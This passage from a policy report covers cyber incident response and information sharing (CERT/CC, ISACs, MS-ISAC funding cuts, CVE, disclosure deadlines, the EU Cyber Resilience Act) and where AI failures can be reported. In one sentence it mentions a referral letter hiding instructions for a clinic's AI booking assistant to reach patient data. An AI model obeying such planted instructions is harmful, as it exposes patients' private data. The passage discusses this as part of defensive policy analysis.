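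CERT/CC had an easier time with funding. In 1989 it expected to need DARPA's money for another three to five years, until Internet users recognized its value and it found other funding. FIRST's *Members & Liaisons*, a list in circulation in 1994, still gives DARPA as CERT/CC's sponsor.

### National teams

*CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (Skierka, Morgus and colleagues, 2015) sorts response teams by whom they serve. An organizational team protects one company, agency or university. A vendor team supports the users of a supplier's products, and a sectoral team serves an industry such as banking. A national team is a country's main point of contact for organizations at home and national teams abroad. In some countries it also helps victims who have no other response team.

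National teams have operated both inside and outside government. Japan's grew out of a working group of network engineers and in 1996 became a nonprofit with funding from the trade ministry. South Korea created its team the same year inside a new government agency. AusCERT, a university project, acted as Australia's national team until 2010.

Most countries now have a national team, but coverage is uneven. Dominioni and Hinkel count one in 96% of the states of Europe, 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. Some national teams serve everyone from ministries to the general public, while others serve only some of these groups, and no agreed definition requires them to do more. A clinic may therefore be unable to get help even in a country that has a national team.

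The Software Engineering Institute still brings these teams together every year. The 21st meeting was held in Denver alongside FIRST's conference, and one focus was how to strengthen national incident response "in the age of artificial intelligence" (Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency, *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference of FIRST*, 2026).

### What mattered and what was luck

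CERT's effect is hard to judge because there is no version of the 1990s without it to compare against, and much of the history comes from people who built it. Still, the failures before and around it give some idea of which features mattered. The clearest example is the single point of contact. In 1988 people had useful information but did not know where to send it, and a staffed telephone line was a cheap remedy. It worked less well as the Internet spread. CERT was in Pittsburgh, in the wrong time zone for Europe, and when the Melissa virus struck in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to gather and summarize its members' reports.

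Neutrality probably helped too. CERT/CC was based at a university, sold no competing product and could not punish anyone, so a laboratory had little to lose by admitting a break-in. The Pentagon funded it, which shows that a team can be neutral enough without being independent of government. But given what Dominioni and Hinkel found about military ties, the NSA center that the defense officials wanted might have had more trouble winning people's trust.

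Callers also had to trust the team to keep their secrets. More than 25 years after the first call, Pethia still would not give details of the case. When a team keeps a case secret, outsiders cannot learn from it or judge how well the team handled it.

Steady public funding let CERT/CC answer calls for years before it had to prove its worth to anyone who might pay for it. The funding also spared the team the search for money that occupied many others, and gave its staff time to help found teams abroad. Such funding was not essential, since AusCERT managed without a government grant at the start.

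Responders were also lucky. The worm was mild, and people noticed it within hours because a faulty check made it clog computers. Experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files or quietly altered them for weeks. A group of UNIX specialists happened to be in Berkeley for a workshop that week and helped analyze the worm. Berkeley also gave its customers the source code, the human-readable form of a program, so skilled people outside the university could study and repair the flaws. Most suppliers kept their source code secret, as the developers of many AI products do now.

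Above all, the Internet of 1988 was small and many of its users were experts. CERT needed only a handful of staff because the person who called could often describe the fault, understand the advice and install the repair. The clinic's office manager can do none of this for a booking assistant. A technical bulletin from a response team would help her no more than the conflicting repairs helped the staff at Los Alamos.

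## How do information sharing centers work, and whom do they leave out?

In the late 1990s the US government wanted companies to warn each other about attacks. Private firms owned most of the country's banks, power lines and telephone networks, and each firm knew mainly about attacks on itself. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which told officials to encourage industry to create an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). It was modeled partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which gathers reports of illness from across the country and looks for patterns. The directive described one center for all private companies, but industry built a separate one for each sector. Financial firms opened the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

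### The path of a warning

Suppose a clerk in a county treasurer's office receives an email that seems to come from the county's paving contractor. It links to a copy of the county's login page, and she types in her password. The next morning the county's only technician notices a login from abroad. He resets the password and forwards the email to the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), the center for US state and local governments.

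The center's analysts pick out details that other members could search for, such as the address of the fake page and the server that sent the email. Security staff call these indicators. The analysts check whether other members have reported the same ones, because a second report would suggest a campaign rather than a single fraud. They also delete the names of the clerk and the county. The federal government's automated exchange similarly doesn't tell other participants who supplied an indicator unless the supplier agrees, according to *Information Sharing and Awareness*, a page from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

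An analyst then marks the warning with a color from the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. Red limits the warning to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets them share it within their own organization and with clients who need it to protect themselves. Green lets them share it with other organizations in the community but not publish it, and clear lets them publish it. Compliance depends on trust, since a member who ignores the colors mainly risks receiving less information in the future.

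The analyst marks the warning amber and sends it by email and through a machine-readable feed. A large city's equipment loads the feed and blocks the fake page. In another county, a technician searches the mail system, finds the same message in three inboxes and deletes it.

The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, releases finished reports to the public about two weeks after members receive them, with restricted material removed, according to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Technical advisories usually appear on its website within 72 hours. The free feed contains indicators that come from open sources or no longer turn up in members' cases, so it is least useful against the attacks members are dealing with now.

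### Why members share too little

The county gained little from reporting the email, because it had already reset the password. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analyzed this problem with an economic model of firms that share security information, as ISAC members do.

To illustrate the main argument, suppose a center has ten members and each suffers one attack a year. Reporting an attack costs the victim $1,000 in staff time, legal advice and the risk that the news gets out. Each report saves the other nine members $300 each, or $2,700 in total. If everyone reports, each member receives nine warnings worth $2,700 in total, spends $1,000 on its own report and comes out $1,700 ahead. A member that keeps quiet while the others report still receives the nine warnings and comes out $2,700 ahead. All ten members have this incentive to keep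 quiet, and if they all do, nobody gains anything.

In the model, a firm that learns from others can reach a given level of security more cheaply, so it spends less on its own defenses. Members save money, but they become safer only if the shared information more than makes up for the reduced spending.

Gordon and his coauthors conclude that sharing needs incentives. In the example, cutting the cost of a report from $1,000 to $400 would not be enough, because the reporting member would still get nothing in return. If the center's analysts also examined the attack and told the member what else the thief had accessed, and that help was worth $600, the benefit of reporting would exceed its cost. A center therefore has reason to offer members help with their own incidents as well as confidentiality.

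In the model, firms have information and decide whether to share it. A town without a technician might never notice the foreign login, and in that case better incentives to share would not lead the town to report it.

### The banks' center and the towns' center

FS-ISAC and MS-ISAC do similar work but have had very different sources of money.

| | FS-ISAC | MS-ISAC until September 2025 | MS-ISAC in mid-2026 |
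|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Largely the federal government | Members and some states, with a subsidy from the nonprofit that runs it |
| Annual fee | Rises with the size of the firm | None | From $1,495 for bodies with budgets under $25 million |
| Members | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in more than 75 countries | 18,574 state and local bodies | 5,618 state and local bodies |
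| Main services | Warnings, automated feeds, meetings, practice exercises | Warnings, a 24-hour operations center, blocking of malicious sites, help with incidents | Much the same, with fewer staff |

Banks have good reasons to pay for their own center. Large banks employ analysts who can write reports and use those written by others. Banks also constantly send each other money, so a bank that helps a competitor stop a thief protects itself too. Towns depend less on each other's security and have much less money.

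MS-ISAC began in the early 2000s and started receiving federal support in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). On March 6, 2025, the government canceled funding for ten categories of its work, including threat analysis and incident response. The Center for Internet Security paid roughly $1 million a month to continue these services until the remaining federal money ended on September 30. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) puts the March cut at $10 million, while Daily Security Review's *DHS Cuts $27M Cybersecurity Support* gives $27 million a year. The larger figure probably includes the services that kept their federal money until September, such as network sensors.

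The center then had to charge for membership, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the lowest fee would rise by $500, to $1,495 a year. By mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*, total membership had fallen by 70%, and 21 states were members, where once all 50 had been. About 2,700 local bodies had their own memberships, and another 2,895 belonged through states that paid for them.

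Some of those members left for reasons other than the price. Washington State withdrew because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result. Kentucky reviewed its own security programs and decided that membership was not worth the money. Thousands of localities had neither canceled nor paid, and the center had begun removing them.

Among the smallest jurisdictions, those in the lowest tier, 254 of 1,592 had free or discounted membership. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) counted eleven states that had committed to paying for all their local governments by February, and there were fifteen by June. Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together* says these deals make more than 25,000 local governments eligible for membership at no charge to themselves. If that figure is close to right for June, only about one in nine had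 enrolled. Most of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States also didn't join when membership was free for everyone, so price is not the only obstacle. A town clerk may never have heard of the center or may not know what to do with its warnings.

The cut probably made this harder to fix. The center reduced its staff, and new members now get a self-guided website tour instead of a welcome session with a person. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" to replace the free services in the near future, though the agency says it still gives local governments free tools and expertise. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the government to resume the funding.

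### Evidence that centers reduce harm

Nobody has shown how many attacks succeeded because towns lost these services. The Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, describes the effect of the cuts on its threat intelligence as "minimal overall" in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. It has an interest in reassuring members who now pay, but the claim is plausible. It still collects data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, slightly fewer than before, and many of the small towns that left probably contributed little. MS-ISAC kept most of its data despite losing more than two-thirds of its members, so the quality of a center's intelligence is a poor guide to how many organizations it protects.

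No published study seems to compare losses at ISAC members with losses at similar non-members. Such a comparison would be difficult because organizations that join are probably more careful to begin with.

Research on the information being shared is more encouraging. In *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published a list of malicious internet domains during the pandemic. Most of the list repeated what industry sources already had. But existing detection systems had flagged only 25% of the domains related to COVID-19 when the group listed them, compared with 58% of the whole list. Volunteers sharing information about one narrow subject had found malicious domains that general services missed. The study did not measure whether anyone avoided an attack as a result.

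The Center for Internet Security's *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* cites a 2025 study that found MS-ISAC's services can exceed $200,000 in market value for one organization. This figure is less useful because it measures what the services would cost elsewhere, not the damage they prevent, and a small town would never have bought most of them.

The loss of federal money has made a better test possible. Researchers could compare towns in states that bought statewide membership with similar towns in states that left. A town does not control its state's decision, so careful towns should not all end up in the same group. The states may differ in other ways, so researchers would need records of attacks from before the cut to account for those differences.

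### Warnings without an analyst

A small organization can use some of a center's services but not others, and the automated feeds are the hardest to use. To join the federal exchange, an organization signs an agreement, sets up a dedicated server and connects it to its security equipment, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). An email listing suspicious addresses is little more useful to an office manager who doesn't know where to search for them. She could act on a warning that describes the fake contractor and tells clerks to phone before changing any bank details, because that takes no technical knowledge.

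Some services do the technical work for the member. MS-ISAC's Malicious Domain Blocking and Reporting checks the internet addresses that a member's computers try to reach and blocks the dangerous ones. Once someone has set up a town's network to use the service, a new warning can protect the town even if nobody there reads it. The town also doesn't need an analyst to get help with an incident, but it does have to notice the incident and know whom to call.

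Many small organizations cannot join a suitable center. MS-ISAC accepts public bodies, including public hospitals and schools, so the two-doctor clinic would have to try Health-ISAC, the health sector's center. A hairdresser or a small charity may not belong to any sector that has a center. ISACs serve organizations that run systems, so affected outsiders, such as the father who developed pneumonia, cannot report their cases to one or receive its warnings.

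AI failures also don't fit the usual form of warning well, because there may be no address to block. To act on a warning about the fasting advice, other clinics would have needed to know the product's name and version, the question that produced the wrong answer, and which patients to phone. A center could send such a warning, and CyberScoop reported in February 2026 that CISA had discussed creating an AI-ISAC.

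### The 2015 sharing law

Legal risk is part of what makes reporting expensive. A company that hands over details of an attack may worry that a regulator or a customer's lawyer will use them against it, and competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reduce these fears. (It has the same initials as the agency CISA, which causes endless confusion.)

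The law protects companies from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats with the government or each other, provided they follow its rules. Public records laws do not apply to what they share. The companies must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. Customers can still sue a company whose carelessness let the attacker in. In the ten-member example, the law would lower the $1,000 cost of a report but would not give the victim anything in return.

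Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. It expired on September 30, 2025, during a dispute over government funding, and Congress revived it on November 12. It lapsed again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. The February renewal was retroactive to the first expiration, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, but companies deciding whether to share during the first gap could not have known that. In September Congress moved the deadline to December 11, 2026, and it had not changed as of late November.

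The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the information sharing law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to include limits on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

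People in the industry disagree about how much damage the uncertainty has done. A security company executive says in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) that some organizations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change," but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Neither gave figures, but both could be right, since firms with years of practice and their own lawyers can keep sharing through a lapse more easily than newcomers can.

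The law's coverage of AI is uncertain too. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) summarizes a November 20 GAO report in which experts said fear of liability was a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. GAO added that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the law predates generative AI. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update.

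Those definitions concern threats to the security of information systems. The law would probably protect a clinic that warned others about a referral letter with hidden instructions for the assistant, because somebody was trying to get at patients' data, but probably not a clinic that warned them about the fasting advice, which involved no attack. The second clinic might still be free to share its warning, but it would have to judge the risk under ordinary law and its contract with the product developer.

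An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, may help when organizations share information with the government. *PCII Protections from Disclosure* explains that owners of critical infrastructure can submit information voluntarily under the act and keep it out of public records, regulatory action and civil lawsuits. The act doesn't protect information that two clinics share only with each other.

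### What ANCHOR-CI protects

Companies and agencies also need somewhere to discuss weaknesses that automated feeds cannot convey. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let them do so in private. The Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. Industry representatives told reporters that some sectors then stopped discussing certain sensitive subjects with the government. On July 1, 2026, the department published a notice creating a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

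The new body has councils for individual sectors, industries that span several sectors, regions, and problems that cross sector lines. They advise the department through CISA. The notice exempts them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory groups to meet in public. CIPAC's meetings were also exempt, though CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents the exemption as a key difference between the two bodies.

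Keeping a meeting private does not protect participants from lawsuits or regulators. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that gave companies the confidence to speak freely under CIPAC. Errol Weiss, chief security officer at Health-ISAC, said the government still needs to address the legal risks that keep companies from sharing information about sensitive incidents. The 2015 law may cover some of what members tell each other, as long as it remains in force and the information fits its definitions.

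CISA also has more control over the new councils. It now approves the councils, their members and their leaders, whereas industry largely organized its own councils under CIPAC. A policy brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this could let the agency bring people together faster in an emergency. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA official who now runs a cross-sector coordination group, warns that the change could weaken the independence that made frank discussion possible. Detailed rules on membership and meetings had not yet been issued when she wrote.

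The department says the councils must include organizations of different sizes and locations, and that rural infrastructure must be represented on the regional ones. A small water utility could therefore take part. But the councils give advice and don't respond to requests for help, and a utility with three employees would have to spare one of them to attend.

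## How does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work, and has it helped?

A sharing center can warn its members that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, but usually only the supplier can fix it. The person who finds the flaw is often an outside researcher or a customer. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the supplier learns of the flaw before the public does. The practice grew out of a long dispute over who should know about a flaw and when.

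### From secrecy to deadlines

In its first decade, CERT/CC passed reports to suppliers in confidence and generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Suppliers under no pressure could leave a flaw unfixed for months, and some ignored or threatened to sue the people who reported flaws. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published flaws in full, sometimes with working attack code. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that customers had a right to protect themselves, and that only embarrassment made suppliers act.

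Suppliers replied that publishing a flaw helped people exploit it who could never have found it themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for worms such as Code Red. But about a month before Code Red appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm used, and many of its customers had not installed it.

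As a compromise, CERT/CC announced in October 2000 that it would publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix existed. It could publish sooner if the flaw was already under attack, or later if the repair was unusually hard. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft protested that the rigid deadline had put its customers at risk. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for suppliers with a fix on the way.

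Since 2021, Project Zero has waited 30 days after an on-time fix before publishing technical details, to give people time to install it. Suppliers get only seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using. In July 2025, the team also began announcing the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw itself. It wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier releasing a fix and other companies adding it to products that contain the same code.

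### One flaw, many suppliers

A deadline is simplest when one company can fix the flaw. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the older edition of CERT/CC's manual, describes the disclosure process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky had many people to tell about a weakness he had discovered in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses of computers. An attacker could insert false addresses into a DNS server, so that people who typed their bank's name correctly would arrive at a copy of its site. The weakness was in the way DNS worked, and products from many suppliers shared it.

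CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* places reporting after discovery, when the finder writes to the supplier or a coordinator. A finder might need a coordinator if the supplier does not answer, or if the finder fears a lawsuit or does not know every company affected. Kaminsky could not safely deal with the suppliers one at a time, since the first to release a fix would have revealed the flaw in everyone else's products. He approached a small group of engineers and Paul Vixie, a veteran developer of DNS software.

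An analyst then validates the report by checking that it is accurate and deciding how urgent it is. Sixteen engineers met at Microsoft on March 31 to confirm the problem and agree on a repair. They chose one that made the attack much harder without revealing exactly how the attack worked. CERT/CC helped bring in other suppliers. On July 8 several large suppliers released fixes together, and CERT/CC published an advisory listing the affected products. The flaw had a single identifier, CVE-2008-1447.

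Kaminsky planned to explain the attack in August and asked other researchers not to speculate before then. On July 21 one of them published a guess that was nearly right, and a security company that knew the details briefly posted them by mistake. Attack code was public within days. Server operators had expected about a month to install the fix but got about two weeks. By the end of July, attackers had used the flaw against an AT&T server in Texas.

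Nobody had consulted the offices that relied on such a server, and they could not install the fix themselves. CERT/CC's current diagram of the process connects the finder, reporter and supplier with solid lines, and uses dotted lines for the coordinator and the deployer because they take part only sometimes. Most deployers learn of a flaw at the same time as the public and attackers.

Cases like this are common because companies now build products from many shared components. FIRST published guidelines for such cases because earlier advice had assumed one finder and one supplier, according to Security Magazine's *FIRST updates coordination principles for multi-party vulnerability coordination and disclosure*.

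### Why a shared name matters

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that the nonprofit MITRE Corporation has run since 1999 with US government funding. MITRE assigns some identifiers itself and authorizes suppliers and researchers in many countries to assign others, as NIST explains. The list has grown from 321 entries in 1999 to more than 300,000 (Rijo 2026, *CVE*).

An identifier lets people who have never met combine what they know about a flaw. In early 2026 an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that was given the number CVE-2026-1731. CISA put that number on its list of flaws under attack. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. A technician could search a scanner's output for the same number to learn whether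 any of her machines had the flaw, then find the fix in BeyondTrust's advisory. If each organization had used its own name for the flaw, she would first have had to work out that the names referred to the same one.

The identifier assigned to a flaw does not show how dangerous that flaw is in a particular office. It is also a poor fit for many AI failures. For example, when an AI system gives bad advice about fasting, the advice may not come from any identifiable piece of faulty code.

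### The contract that nearly ended

In April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE Program's board that its government contract was about to expire. The website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new entries after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA, which pays for the program, extended the contract the night before the deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that the extension was for 11 months.

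Within days of the scare, CVE board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that would depend less on one government, and Luxembourg's response center introduced a decentralized numbering system (The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes both). The European Union also has its own database. These backups protect against a lapse in US government support, but if each numbered flaws independently, people would lose the common name for each flaw that made the list useful.

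CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the CVE contract. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* cites unnamed sources who say the program has moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE board heard in January 2026 that there would be no funding gap in March. But according to daily.dev's summary of her article, even board members have little insight into the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how long the protection lasts.

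CISA argues that it should keep control of the CVE program because private owners would put shareholders ahead of national security. But the CVE Foundation would have no shareholders, and the program nearly stopped because it depended on one agency's contract. In June 2026, lawmakers were preparing an amendment to the annual defense bill that would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could keep the program from adapting.

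### The surge of 2026

The program needs to adapt because AI has made flaws much easier to find. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new identifiers in 2026 by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. VulnCheck's count had already passed the 96,000 projected for the whole year, a figure Mascellino (2026) cited in September in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*.

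Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Many people seem to be doing this. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, vulnerability reports quadrupled in early 2026 and the number of reporters more than doubled, with no single reporter accounting for more than about 3% of the reports (Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026)). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that organizations that assign identifiers have also been clearing backlogs, which accounts for some of the growth. A higher count therefore does not mean software has become worse by the same amount.

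Someone still has to validate each finding, contact the supplier and test a fix. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had produced 23,019 findings. The Next Web reported that by July, the company's public ledger listed 1,611 of them, 126 had become published CVEs, and more than 150 had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without any update. By November 9, the number of published CVEs attributed to Anthropic had reached 442. These figures don't show whether Anthropic or the suppliers caused the delay, and many of the suppliers may be volunteers maintaining free software.

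CISA acknowledges that the volume strains triage, coordination and the assignment of identifiers. Its September plan for the CVE program proposes ways to measure quality but sets no targets. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) said the plan also leaves out the problem of identifying software consistently. That matters to small offices because a program can't automatically match a flaw to a product when the two records use different names for the product. The US government has also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate vulnerabilities. Specialists interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold it, but said it could help organizations decide what to fix first.

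Attackers use only a small fraction of all these flaws, but researchers disagree about whether the number exploited is rising. Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's July figures showed roughly 200 exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in each of the two previous years. VulnCheck also puts the exploited share of all CVEs at a steady 1.4%, which would mean twice as many exploited flaws if the total has doubled. These counts use different sources and time limits, so they can't show which view is right. By any of them, an office does not need to deal with 100,000 emergencies, provided somebody tells it which few flaws concern its equipment.

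### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

The best-known test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and compared how quickly suppliers released fixes before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure multiplied the instantaneous probability of a fix by nearly two and a half. For example, if a supplier had a 2% chance of releasing a fix on a given day while the flaw was secret, it would have an almost 5% chance once the flaw was public.

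Suppliers also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, which suggests that the coordinator's involvement had some effect of its own. However, the flaws that were published or kept secret were not randomly chosen. Finders may have been more likely to publish flaws that were about to be fixed anyway, and CERT/CC may have chosen the more important cases. The analysis accounted for severity and other differences, but some of this bias could remain. The data also come from the early 2000s, when few suppliers had a team for handling reports.

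Project Zero's own records are consistent with this. Ryan Schoen reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) that suppliers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. There is no comparison group, and most of these suppliers were large companies that expected Google to enforce its deadline. The evidence is enough to justify a deadline, but it doesn't show that 45 days is better than 90.

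### Does disclosure increase attacks?

Even if publishing flaws speeds up repairs, it could do more harm than good by causing many more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attacks on honeypots, which are computers that researchers put online as bait. When a supplier released a fix for a flaw that had been secret, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, but a fix for an already public flaw reduced attacks. The jump probably happened because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old program with the fixed one.

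*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they disclosed through restricted channels. Immediate publication brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, though it did not change the total volume. That supports giving the supplier a head start. The effect was larger in periods when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to keep up. If the pattern still holds, the surge of 2026 makes immediate publication more harmful than it was during the study period.

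AI may also be shortening the time between a fix and the first attack. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and turn published fixes into attacks. An analyst at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Such averages depend heavily on which flaws the analyst includes, but even 72 hours is short for an organization that gets computer support once a month.

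### The fix that nobody installs

Small organizations often fail at the last step, installing the update. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2023*, only 31% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, down from 43% in 2021. The survey found that such declines came mainly from the smallest firms, while large businesses had hardly changed. These figures measure policies rather than installed updates, and some firms without a policy may leave automatic updates switched on.

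Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. Organizations fully repaired only about 54% of them over the year, and the median repair took 32 days. The sample was not limited to small organizations, and those with nobody watching for advisories probably do worse.

Suppose the clinic's internet router has a serious flaw. The finder reports it privately, the supplier releases a fix in 60 days, and the advisory carries the right CVE number. Everybody has followed the procedure, but the office manager doesn't read advisories or know the router's model, so she doesn't install the fix. Publication has left her worse off, because attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Her booking assistant is easier to protect in this respect, since its developer runs the software and can repair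 it for all its clinics at once.

Telling operators directly that their systems are vulnerable can lead more of them to make repairs. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment conducted after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. About three weeks after the public announcement, the researchers searched the Internet for servers that were still vulnerable, notified one randomly chosen group of operators and made the others wait. In the notified group, 39.5% began repairs, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most research on disclosure. Even so, most of the notified operators had still not begun repairs when the researchers wrote to the second group.

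### When disclosure becomes a legal duty

Disclosure remains largely voluntary for private companies in the United States. In July 2026, CISA and agencies from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued new guidance on running disclosure programs. Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect a product's security and actively exploited vulnerabilities in products with digital elements, such as apps, smartwatches and baby monitors. The act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

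ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the timetable:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Notification with a first assessment | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

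The manufacturer files the report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The authorities receive these reports in confidence, although Brombach calls them public. The act separately requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

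The duty differs from ordinary coordinated disclosure because governments may learn of a flaw before anyone can fix it. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves and tempt intelligence agencies. The final act lets the first response team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, which limits how many people know about the flaw but does not remove the risk. The argument for accepting this risk is that attackers already know about an exploited flaw, so secrecy protects customers less than it would if only the finder knew. That argument does not apply to China's rules, in force since 2021, which give suppliers 48 hours to report flaws to the government whether or not anyone has exploited them.

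The European platform has operated for less than three months, too short to show whether reports lead to faster repairs. The act also leaves gaps for small deployers. It covers online services mainly when a product depends on them to function, so a booking assistant that exists only as a web service may fall outside it. It also doesn't require the clinic to install updates. The act's main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to maintain a coordinated disclosure policy, supply security updates and, where applicable, turn on automatic installation by default, which could help when a clinic doesn't install updates itself.

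## Where can an AI failure be reported today, and who acts on the report?

A flaw in an AI system can be reported to at least a dozen places, most of them only a few years old. A flaw in an office router, by contrast, can be reported through a procedure that suppliers and coordinators have practiced for decades. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve of these AI channels and found that even experienced AI researchers had trouble working out which to use. The channels differ most in what the person reporting gets back, which ranges from practical help to nothing.

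### From practical help to a database entry

The table covers eleven of the twelve, as their forms stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Channel | What people can report | What the reporter may get back | Fields on the form (required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Security incidents, above all in government and critical infrastructure | Support in responding to the attack | 28–45 (18–20) |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any product | Coordination with the suppliers affected | 23–29 (13) |
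| Vulnerability forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Vulnerabilities in the company's own systems | A fix, and in some programs a reward | 7–20 (4–9) |
| 0DIN, run by Mozilla | Flaws in any AI system | Contact with the supplier, sometimes a reward | 10 (9) |
| OpenAI's content form | Output that breaks OpenAI's policies or users' expectations | A correction, if OpenAI decides to make one | 12–15 (6–9) |
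| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents, mainly attacks on AI | A contribution to shared knowledge of attacks | 53 (15) |
| AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, AVID | Incidents or flaws in any AI system | A public record | 10–19 (6–9) |

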